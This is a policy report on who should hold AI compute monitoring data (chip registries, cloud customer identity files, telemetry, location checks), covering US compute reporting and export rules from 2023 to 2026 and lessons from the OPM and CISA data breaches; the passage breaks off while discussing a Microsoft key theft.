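# Who should hold compute monitoring data: governments, vendors or trusted intermediaries

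## What compute monitoring data is and who could hold it

"Compute" means processing power, and compute monitoring data is records about the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI): who owns the advanced chips, where they are, who rents them, which large models developers train on them and how heavily the hardware is used. Companies already keep many of these records to bill customers and repair machines. Governments want access for safety and export control, and someone has to decide whether a government agency, the companies, an outside body or several holders together should keep the records. The choice matters because a record that helps an inspector find a smuggled chip can also help a rival learn what the chip's owner is building.

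Regulators are interested in hardware because it is easier to watch than software. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed, and that an outsider can measure what those chips do. Lawmakers have based rules on such measurements. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train (an operation is a single addition or multiplication), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. These rules have relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

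Export control is a separate reason to monitor compute. A company barred from buying American chips can still rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gave this as the reason for its November rule on remote access to chips (BIS, 2026).

A hypothetical cloud company in Malaysia owns 16,000 advanced accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and rents them to several customers. The largest customer, a start-up that trains language models, rents 10,000 of the chips, and a bank and a few research groups share the rest. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required a licence for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, except for qualifying US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker, will also make its monitoring tool compulsory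 for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The US government and Nvidia therefore both have reason to want this company's records.

### The records

A chip registry is a list of advanced chips with the owner and location of each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a unique identifier for every top-end chip and a registry that tracks each chip from the factory through the data centre to its destruction. Chipmakers would write the first entries, and sellers and owners would add one at each transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have manufacturers report production volumes and technical specifications, which inspectors would check against factory logs and customs papers. The Malaysian company's entries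 would show how much capacity it has and how fast it is expanding, but not what the chips are doing.

Cloud companies compile customer identity files, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what providers typically collect already: legal names, billing addresses, bank and card details, government identity documents and the internet addresses customers connect from. A stricter check would trace the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the customer. These files link a rented machine to a real organisation, but they are fairly easy to falsify and contain more personal information than any other compute monitoring data.

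Developers report training runs, as do cloud companies where the law requires them to report on their customers. A report might state the amount of compute, the results of safety tests and the measures that protect the finished model from theft, so nobody has to infer them. But the party with the most to hide may be the one writing the report, so regulators want other records to compare it with.

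A location check tests whether a chip is where the registry places it. Servers at known sites send the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the servers time the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers narrow the area. The chip and whoever runs the servers jointly produce the record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts it as an advantage that the method may reveal only a chip's general location. A check might distinguish a data centre in Johor from one in Shanghai but not from one in nearby Singapore. Anyone who extracts the key from the chip can fake its replies.

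Telemetry consists of measurements that machines send automatically. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine counters built into Nvidia chips once a second, including utilisation, memory use, power draw and temperature. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine chip models and used them to train a classifier, which distinguished ML training from other work with 98.2% accuracy without using the customer's code. The chip generates the readings, and software from the cloud company or the chipmaker collects them.

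A coarser kind of telemetry can be collected without data from the chips. In a large training run the chips alternate, about once a second, between calculating and exchanging results, and the building's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for that rhythm. When the operator made no effort to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using two or more power readings a second. The power traces came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one, and other machinery with a similar cycle would also set the detector off. Still, the result means that anyone who can clamp a meter to the supply cable is a possible collector of monitoring data.

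Compute monitoring data does not include the customer's code or training data. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already collect billing records and measurements of whole clusters, and some collect readings from individual machines, but by design they typically cannot inspect or retain what the customer is computing. This protection is real but partial. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of chips running several well-known language models and found patterns distinct enough to help identify the model.

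### What utilisation records give away

The most revealing calculation needs no special skill. Suppose each of the 16,000 accelerators can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) the chips perform 40% of what they could. Then

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting and distinguish a theoretical version from an empirical one. The theoretical version needs only billing records and multiplies the chips' peak speed by the rental time. For the Malaysian company, that gives a ceiling of about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The empirical version uses utilisation readings to estimate how much computation the chips actually did.

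The figure of 1.7 × 10²⁵ covers the whole company, so on its own it only sets an upper limit on what any one customer could have trained. With the record of which customer had which machines, the start-up's share can be calculated as 1.04 × 10²⁵, just past the EU threshold, which it would have crossed on the 29th day. Both an EU official and a competitor would want to know that. Someone who follows the daily readings can also see when the run began, how often it broke down and when it stopped, and can make a decent guess at when a new model will go on sale.

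This estimate is rough for two reasons. The 40% must be the share of peak operations that the chips performed, but the standard utilisation counter measures the share of time a chip was busy, which is usually higher. An analyst has to correct for this with other readings, such as power draw or memory traffic. The total also covers everything the start-up ran that month, including abandoned experiments. Even an estimate that was off by 50% would still give a competitor a good idea of the project's scale.

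### What it means to hold a record

Proposals tend to say that some agency or company should "hold" the data. Holding can cover four powers, which different parties can have: collecting a record, storing it, reading it, and deciding who else may read it. For example, the Malaysian company could collect readings from its own machines and send them, encrypted, to a storage firm that cannot read them, while a court decides whether an investigator gets the key. The custodian is the party that stores the record and can disclose, alter or delete it, whether or not it has the other powers.

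Much of the argument over custody is about where to separate these powers. Heim and colleagues distinguish keeping records from reporting them. They argue that in many cases cloud companies should keep the information and give it to a government only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. They also suggest exception reporting, in which a company keeps its routine records and tells the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government then reads much less, but must rely on the company's judgment of what looks suspicious. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) considers limiting collection itself. A system could send data only when a company chooses to prove something about its own computing, so that a regulator gains no power of remote monitoring.

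"Confidential computing" uses encryption and hardware to keep a customer's data unreadable even to the owner of the machine that stores it. Heim and colleagues hope that this would prevent governments from forcing cloud companies to hand over sensitive data. It would help protect code and model files, but it does little for billing and identity records, because the cloud company must read those to do business.

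### Possible custodians

Four models of custody recur, and they distribute the powers differently.

| Model | Who collects | Who stores | Who reads | Who decides on further access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government database | Companies, under a legal duty | An agency | The agency | The agency, within its statute |
| Vendor records | The chipmaker or cloud company | The same company | The same company | The company, unless a legal order overrides it |
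| Independent custodian | Companies or inspectors | A separate body | That body's staff | The body, under its founding rules |
| Split custody | Companies or inspectors | One or more holders, in unreadable form | Nobody alone | A set number of holders, acting together |

With a government database, an agency holds the records itself and can search them without asking anyone else, so it can quickly notice when a chip on the Malaysian company's list also appears on someone else's.

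Vendor records stay with the company that makes or operates the hardware, which gathers them in the course of business and hands over specified items when the law requires. Operators and manufacturers have different information. The Malaysian cloud company knows its own customers well but knows nothing about other data centres, while Nvidia could see machines at many sites without necessarily knowing who rents them.

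An independent custodian is a body separate from both the regulator and the companies whose activity the records describe. It might be a non-profit, an industry-funded utility or an international organisation. Some work as an escrow, releasing the data only on conditions fixed in advance. A formally independent custodian still depends on whoever funds it and appoints its directors, and it can come to serve that industry or government instead of its stated duty. This is usually called capture.

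Split custody relies on encryption as well as rules. The cloud company encrypts its records and divides the key into, say, five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. The Malaysian regulator, BIS, the cloud company and two outside bodies could hold one share each. No single holder could then read the start-up's utilisation history or block an investigation by refusing to cooperate, but any three could collude to read all the records.

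### What can go wrong

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that badly scoped or insecure monitoring could threaten personal privacy and commercially sensitive information. This warning covers four separate risks that affect different people.

A breach occurs when an outsider copies, alters or destroys records without authorization. It exposes people named in identity files to fraud and harms customers by leaking their plans. If the intruder alters entries, it also harms the public the monitoring was meant to protect, because the record of a missing chip can be erased. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good cloud security stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. Those groups are the most likely to want a map of another country's AI hardware.

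Insider abuse is when someone with permission to read the records uses them for a purpose the rules do not allow. A clerk might sell the start-up's training schedule, or a minister might order a search for something to use against a critic's company. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield expect centralised control over compute to give officials more opportunities for corruption or power-seeking. The victim is whichever firm or person the insider has a reason to look up. Stronger security against outsiders does not prevent this abuse, because the insider is authorised to log in.

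Commercial misuse occurs when the custodian, or someone who received a record from the custodian, uses the record for business advantage without the agreement of the party it describes. It can be hard to distinguish from ordinary business practice, because Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already use customer records to market new services and pass some to outside firms for promotion. The victims are customers who compete with the custodian or its partners, and several large cloud companies build AI models themselves or have close financial ties to a company that does. If the Malaysian company launched its own language model, it would know its start-up customer's progress from day to day. A chipmaker with the same readings could tell which buyers were running short of capacity and charge them more.

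A foreign demand is a legal order from one country's government requiring a custodian to hand over records about activity in another country. Lawyers call any disclosure under such an order compelled access, whether the government is foreign or domestic. The order may be lawful in the custodian's country, but it harms customers who have no say in that country's laws, the government where the activity takes place, which loses control over information about its own industry, and the custodian, whose foreign clients may leave. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed, and they expect governments generally to be tempted to misuse any access that an oversight scheme gives them. The Malaysian start-up's exposure to such demands therefore depends largely on whether its utilisation history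 is stored on a server in Johor, with a chipmaker in California or both, because each additional copy may let another country's courts order its disclosure.

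## US compute reporting rules, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States has tried several ways of dividing custody of compute data between government and companies. The White House first told developers to report large training runs to the Commerce Department. The department then proposed that cloud companies keep identity files on their foreign customers, and later offered foreign data centres easier access to chips if they accepted reporting and security conditions. All three schemes had stalled or ended by mid-2025. A November 2026 rule, the only one now in force, requires data centres in any country to find out who owns their customers before renting out large numbers of American chips.

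### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health, to report their current and planned training and the security around it (Federal Register, 2023). Developers also had to report who owned and possessed the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the model did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

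The order required the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters were subject to reporting, and set interim thresholds. These covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. They also covered any cluster whose machines sat in one data centre, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

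The hypothetical Malaysian cloud company owns 16,000 accelerators, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster would need 100,000 of them to be reportable. The company's start-up customer, running 10,000 chips at 40% of their peak, would take 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations but only about seven hours to reach 10²³. Commerce would therefore have received reports from a handful of companies about general-purpose models, and possibly from small laboratories about biological ones.

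The order gave custody of these reports to the government. Companies measured their own activity, wrote the reports and sent them to the Commerce Department. Section 4.2 set no deadline for deleting the reports and did not limit which other agencies could read them.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. The act also lets the President obtain records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The government can therefore obtain records that stay on a company's servers, provided officials can connect their request to national defence.

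### The survey and the proposed quarterly reports

BIS, the export control agency within Commerce, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Major AI developers and providers of computing power had answered by September, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

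On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. Each report would cover the past quarter and the company's plans for the following six months. A company that no longer met the criteria, such as a developer that had stopped training large models, would have to keep filing for most of another two years, until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed.

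This would have given one agency the near-term training plans of every leading American developer and the locations of the largest clusters. Because the order also required companies to describe their physical and digital security, anyone who broke into the agency's files could have learned which models were worth stealing and how their owners protected them. The survey had presumably already gathered a smaller set of the same information.

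Unlike scattered records, central storage would have let BIS compare what developers reported about their training with what cluster owners reported about their machines. If a cloud company had declared a cluster of 100,000 accelerators and no developer had declared a training run on it, officials would have had reason to ask questions. The comparison would have been much weaker where a developer owned its cluster, because the same company would have written both reports. It also would not have supplied the independent technical check on developers' figures that Ansari found missing.

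The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement stressed that models should resist cyberattacks and carry little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. Beyond these safety concerns, the proposal argued that the government needed the information to decide whether to "stimulate development" of dual-use models or support particular types of them. This purpose fits the Defense Production Act, which exists to keep American industry ready to supply the military. But it makes insider abuse harder to define, because an official who read one developer's plans and then recommended public money for a competitor might have been using the information as the proposal described.

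BIS promised to treat every submission as confidential under its survey regulations and section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section forbids officials to publish or disclose this information unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence, and it makes wilful disclosure a crime. These rules gave a company real protection against publication of its training schedule, but much less against other uses of the schedule inside the executive branch, whose head could also lift confidentiality.

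The proposal had not become a final rule when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarised it in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), using a copy dated November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 returned to some of the same tasks, but it relies on voluntary oversight of advanced models and does not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

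It is unclear what happened to the survey answers. Revoking the order in January 2025 ended the companies' duty to report, but it did not by itself remove earlier answers from Commerce's files or let companies withdraw them, and federal law generally forbids agencies to destroy records except on an approved schedule. The answers' confidentiality also survived, because it came from a statute rather than the order. Anyone designing a government database should decide in advance what happens to the data if a new president ends the programme.

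### Customer identification by cloud providers

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Commerce published a proposal in January 2024. Under the order's instructions, providers would keep routine customer identity files themselves and report large training runs to the government.

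The identity files were to cover foreign customers, including those who bought through foreign resellers. For reseller accounts, the Federal Register text lists the minimum contents: the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses used for access, with the date and time of each access. The access records make this more intrusive than an ordinary identity check, since they show when a customer's staff work and roughly where. The order required resellers to store the files securely and limit others' access to them. Under the January proposal, companies would have kept identity records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account, and providers would have certified their procedures to Commerce each year.

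An American provider would have had to report a customer's identity to Commerce only if a foreign person used its services to train a model with potential for malicious hacking. The provider would also have had to report the training run. Until Commerce chose another test, the rule covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

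If the Malaysian company had resold capacity from an American provider instead of buying its own chips, it would have checked the start-up's identity and kept the file in Malaysia. The start-up's month of training used about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold, so nothing about it would have gone to the US government. If the training had used ten times as many operations on a big enough cluster, the Malaysian company would have reported it to the American provider, which would have passed the report to the Commerce Department.

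Sending the report through the provider creates a risk of commercial misuse. The provider learns which of its reseller's customers is training a very large model, and it may build such models itself. Sending the report straight to Commerce would have avoided this risk, but the department would have had to deal directly with a great many foreign firms.

The cloud reports would also have had different legal protection from the survey responses. Commerce was to write the cloud rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President authority over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Section 705(d) covers information the government obtains under the Defense Production Act, so it would not automatically have covered the cloud reports. Their protection would have depended on more general laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees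 to reveal trade secrets.

Commerce had not made the proposal final when Trump revoked Biden's order, but part of the proposal's legal basis survived. Trump left in place Executive Order 13984, on identifying foreign cloud customers, which he had signed in January 2021. The proposed reports on foreign training runs were based on Biden's order, so the revocation removed their legal basis.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

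In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tied oversight to chip purchases. The rule sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Buyers in the top tier would need no licence, those in the middle tier could generally expect to get one, and those in the bottom tier, which included China, could expect a refusal.

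A data centre operator could also apply to become a "validated end user". Once BIS approves the operator, exporters can ship to it without a licence for each shipment. In return, the operator agrees to meet security conditions, report to BIS and allow on-site reviews. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) presents the rule as this kind of exchange, with the best American chips and models going to those who would accept safeguards. According to JD Supra (2025), BIS was closely monitoring locations, end users and end uses.

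Under this arrangement, the operator would have kept its own detailed records, while BIS received periodic reports and could visit. This is a practical way to monitor foreign data centres because the operator agrees to inspection in order to get hardware, so the United States does not need a treaty with the host country. However, the customers whose use the operator reports have no part in that agreement. For example, an operator in Malaysia could give BIS access to information about a Malaysian bank.

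Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and some security duties for approved data centres would not have started until January 2026. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The reporting conditions therefore cannot have produced many records, and may have produced none.

A licence requirement in force since November 2023 outlasted the rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports*, 2026). Exporters therefore had to investigate who owned their buyers while the larger schemes were collapsing.

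The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also started to use licences to extend identity checks further down the supply chain. Its rule of 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allowed case-by-case approval of some sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents. An export had to meet conditions that included customer identification, safeguards on remote access and third-party testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

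### The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS now takes a stricter view of some past rentals to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legality of those rentals contestable.

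The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, as BIS acknowledged when releasing it. Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the 132-page rule without the usual notice and public comment, according to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still change the terms.

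The central requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a licence for supplying advanced chips to certain data centres. A supplier needs one if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

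If the Malaysian company's accelerators reach 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, each has a performance of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, and

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The company would need to monitor any Chinese-owned customer with access to more than 750 of its 16,000 chips. Executive Order 14110 covered only clusters of about 100,000 such chips or more. The new threshold also counts "linked" data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a customer's chips across several connected sites.

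The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre begins serving such customers on this scale after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, which is 17 February 2027. If a Chinese company bought the Malaysian start-up in the middle of its training run, the cloud company would need a licence to keep renting the start-up 10,000 chips.

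To comply, a data centre has to establish who ultimately owns each large customer and how much computing power that customer can use, and keep both facts up to date. The rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. This is close to the beneficial-owner check that Heim and colleagues discussed for cloud companies, but it requires fewer of the bank details and access logs in the 2024 scheme. An exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, is harder to check, because a data centre that relies on it needs some idea of what the customer is computing. Cloud companies typically cannot inspect this, so the data centre will probably have to take the customer's word.

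The company does this checking and stores the results, and BIS learns of them mainly when someone applies for a licence. An application must identify the buyer and the intended use, and officials at Commerce, State, Defense and Energy may all review it. A Malaysian operator that wants to serve a Chinese-owned customer will therefore disclose that customer to several US agencies.

BIS will receive more complete information about sales to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule singles out as diversion risks. The licence requirement for Malaysia also applies to the other four, and an exporter that uses the exception for US-headquartered buyers must report to BIS. Together, the licences and reports should give the agency a record of most lawful shipments to the five countries, the beginnings of a government chip registry. The record would not show whether a chip stayed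 where the exporter sent it, a gap that the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's requirements for cloud firms address.

The rule also amends the parts of the export regulations on special reports and recordkeeping. The general recordkeeping rules have long required the parties to an export transaction to keep their documents for five years and produce them when BIS asks. BIS cannot easily search a company's office in Johor, for example, but it can refuse the company its next shipment. In the rule, BIS warns that foreign companies involved in evasion may face export bans, and that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

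The Export Control Reform Act protects information held by BIS much as the Defense Production Act protected the survey. Section 1761(h) exempts licence applications, required reports and investigation files from public release unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. It does not allow Commerce to withhold them from Congress. Neither law gives a foreign customer named in a file a say in whether the file is released.

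Legally protected information can still leak through routine mistakes. BIS advises companies commenting on the November rule to print the public version of a confidential submission and scan the paper copy, because badly applied digital redactions can leave the hidden text readable.

### Where each record went

| Rule | Record | Main custodian | Government access | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and 2024 survey | Training plans, safety tests, large clusters | Commerce | Direct | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
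| January 2024 cloud proposal | Foreign customers' identity; their largest training runs | Cloud companies and resellers for identity; Commerce for training runs | Yearly certification; reports above the threshold | Not final when the order ended |
| September 2024 BIS proposal | Quarterly updates on training and clusters | BIS | Direct | Not final when the order ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Use and security of approved data centres | Operators | Reports and on-site reviews | BIS never enforced it, and rescinded it in November 2026 |
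| Remote access rule | Customers' ownership and capacity; chip sales to five countries | Companies for customer files; BIS for licences and sales reports | Applications, reports and records on request | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The plans of 2023 and 2024 mostly left customer identity with the providers and sent reports on large training runs to Commerce. The exception was a foreign company training a very large model, whose name would have been included in the report. For all other customers, the arrangement resembled what Heim and colleagues recommended, with providers keeping routine records and the government learning only about activity above a set threshold.

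The rule now in force instead bases disclosure on a customer's nationality and the capacity it can rent, whether or not it trains anything. A Chinese-owned firm that rents 800 chips to run a finished model can have its identity sent to BIS through a licence application, while an American-owned developer can rent 10,000 chips for a record-breaking training run without triggering the same requirement. This suits export control, where the buyer's identity is the main concern. It is much less useful for AI safety, because a dangerous model could come from a company of any nationality.

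## Breaches of government registries: personnel files and chemical plants

The licence applications and sales reports now going to BIS will build up into a sensitive government file, and US agencies have lost control of such files before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that intruders had copied records on about 22 million people. In January 2024 someone broke into a device at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other agencies protect their networks. The device was attached to a CISA system in which chemical companies had filed their security plans.

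### The personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran background investigations on people who needed a security clearance. The files recorded whether an applicant had used illegal drugs, got into financial trouble or seen a professional about their mental health. Intruders took records on 21.5 million people, according to *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies. They also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million of those people, and the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees, many of whom were also among the 21.5 million. About 1.8 million of the 21.5 million had never applied for a clearance and were mostly applicants' spouses and partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management*.

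Attackers first got into OPM's network in July 2012. The agency learned of it in March 2014, when a Homeland Security response team reported that data was leaving the network. Officials decided to watch the intruder to gather intelligence. Krebs on Security (2016) set out what happened next, using the timeline that congressional investigators compiled. On 7 May 2014, while OPM was still watching the first intruder, a second logged in with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background checks. OPM removed the first intruder on 27 May and thought it had solved the problem. The second intruder copied the background files in July and August, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints in March 2015. OPM found the first sign of the second intruder on 15 April 2015, more than eleven months after the intruder first logged in.

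Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that OPM could have prevented the theft and that its leaders had ignored repeated warnings from their own inspector general. At the time, 99% of users needed only a password to log in, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Federal agencies were already supposed to require a second proof of identity, such as a card, and the investigators thought this would have stopped the second intruder from getting back in. Biometric Update reported that OPM had also let some systems' formal security authorisations lapse. OPM did not log traffic in and out of the background-check system until March 2014. A committee employee told Nextgov that the government will probably never know what the attackers touched during a period of about 17 months.

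Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report because he thought it was too lenient on contractors. His objection matters for custody because every contractor with a login to a government database in practice shares custody of it.

### What a complete collection adds

A single stolen file may describe someone of no interest to a foreign intelligence service, but with millions of files the service can search for every official with large debts or look up any American it happens to meet. US intelligence director James Clapper called China the "leading suspect" in the OPM theft, and China rejected the accusation. Senator Ben Sasse wrote that China might now have the largest spy-recruiting database in history.

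A nearly complete collection also exposes the people missing from it. The CIA did its own background checks, so its officers had no OPM files, even those working in embassies under cover as State Department staff. Anyone with the stolen files could check a list of an embassy's diplomats for names without a file. The CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing for this reason, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Krebs on Security.

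Comparing an embassy's staff list with stolen personnel files reveals spies only if the files are close to complete. Suppose an embassy lists 200 diplomats, of whom 10 are really CIA officers. If the stolen files cover 99% of the 190 genuine diplomats, about 12 names on the list will have no file, and 10 of those will be spies. If the files cover only half of the genuine diplomats, 105 names will have no file, and still only 10 will be spies. Regulators also look for what is missing, so they want a registry to be complete, but that makes it worth stealing for the same reason.

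Before the breach, OPM had tried to take over the intelligence agencies' clearance database, Scattered Castles, and create a single system for all government employees. The agencies refused because they thought a merged system would be more vulnerable to hacking. The press reported that some sharing between the systems had begun by 2014, but officials denied that the theft had affected Scattered Castles. Keeping the databases apart seems to have protected the contents of the CIA's files, but it did not hide whose files were missing from OPM's. A chip registry that left out military clusters would have the same flaw, because a thief could look for large data centres with no entry.

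### The chemical facilities tool

A chip registry would have more in common with CISA's chemical records. From 2007 the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required private companies to tell the government where they kept dangerous materials and how they guarded them. Through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a company first reported its address, the amount and concentration of each listed chemical and the containers it used. CISA classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Those sites then had to file an assessment of their weak points and a plan covering barriers, alarms and computer security. Many also sent CISA the names and birth dates of staff to check against the terrorist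 watchlist.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA stopped inspecting sites and closed the tool to new registrations. Companies no longer had to report anything, but the agency kept the information they had already filed.

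The intrusion took place from 23 to 26 January 2024, almost six months after the authority expired. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder planted a malicious program on a device connected to the tool and returned to it several times over two days. CISA found no sign that the intruder had got beyond the device or taken any data. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where that kind of access could not reach them. It still warned companies that the intruder might have seen their surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans and staff names. CISA did not answer questions about who was responsible, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*.

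The CISA breach was probably a near miss, and it counts somewhat in favour of government custody. CISA noticed the intruder within days, while OPM took eleven months, and CISA's encryption appears to have held. But CISA no longer had the legal authority to collect the files it was protecting.

The approved schedule for these records, in the Department of Homeland Security's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2007), required officials to destroy a site's survey and vulnerability assessment ten years after the facility became inactive. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2016) reported no change to this part of the schedule. If the end of the programme made a facility "inactive", its files would be due for destruction in 2033. If not, CISA could keep them until ten years after the facility itself became inactive.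 The schedule did not specify what should happen if the law expired first.

CISA had the least reason to keep the names of vetted staff. When the programme ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people against the watchlist. The department told GAO that these checks had found 13 people on the watchlist over the programme's life. The checks required a stored list of names, but they stopped in July 2023 and CISA still had the names in January 2024.

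The argument for keeping the site files was better. After a 409 to 1 vote, CISA could reasonably expect Congress to revive the programme, and deletion would have forced 3,200 sites to file everything again. Officials also told GAO that the programme's data had informed a draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry, which they completed in February 2025. But the data was becoming less useful to the government. GAO's auditors found the inspection and enforcement records unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them properly. The data would probably stay useful to a thief for longer, since a plant's fences and storage tanks may not change for years.

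For a chip registry, the law could require the agency to disconnect the database from outside networks on the day its authority lapses, and to destroy the contents after 90 days unless the legislature renews the programme. This rule would have required CISA to destroy the chemical files by 26 October 2023, three months before the intrusion. It would need an exception for open investigations, but the exception should cover only the files needed for those investigations.

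### Are companies any safer?

Two recent thefts weaken the case for responding to these breaches by leaving compute records with the companies, even though companies can pay for better security than a personnel office.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government read email on Microsoft's servers. The servers give access to anyone with a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys, and the group had stolen a key and used it to sign its own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process contributed to a major outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government accounts as well.

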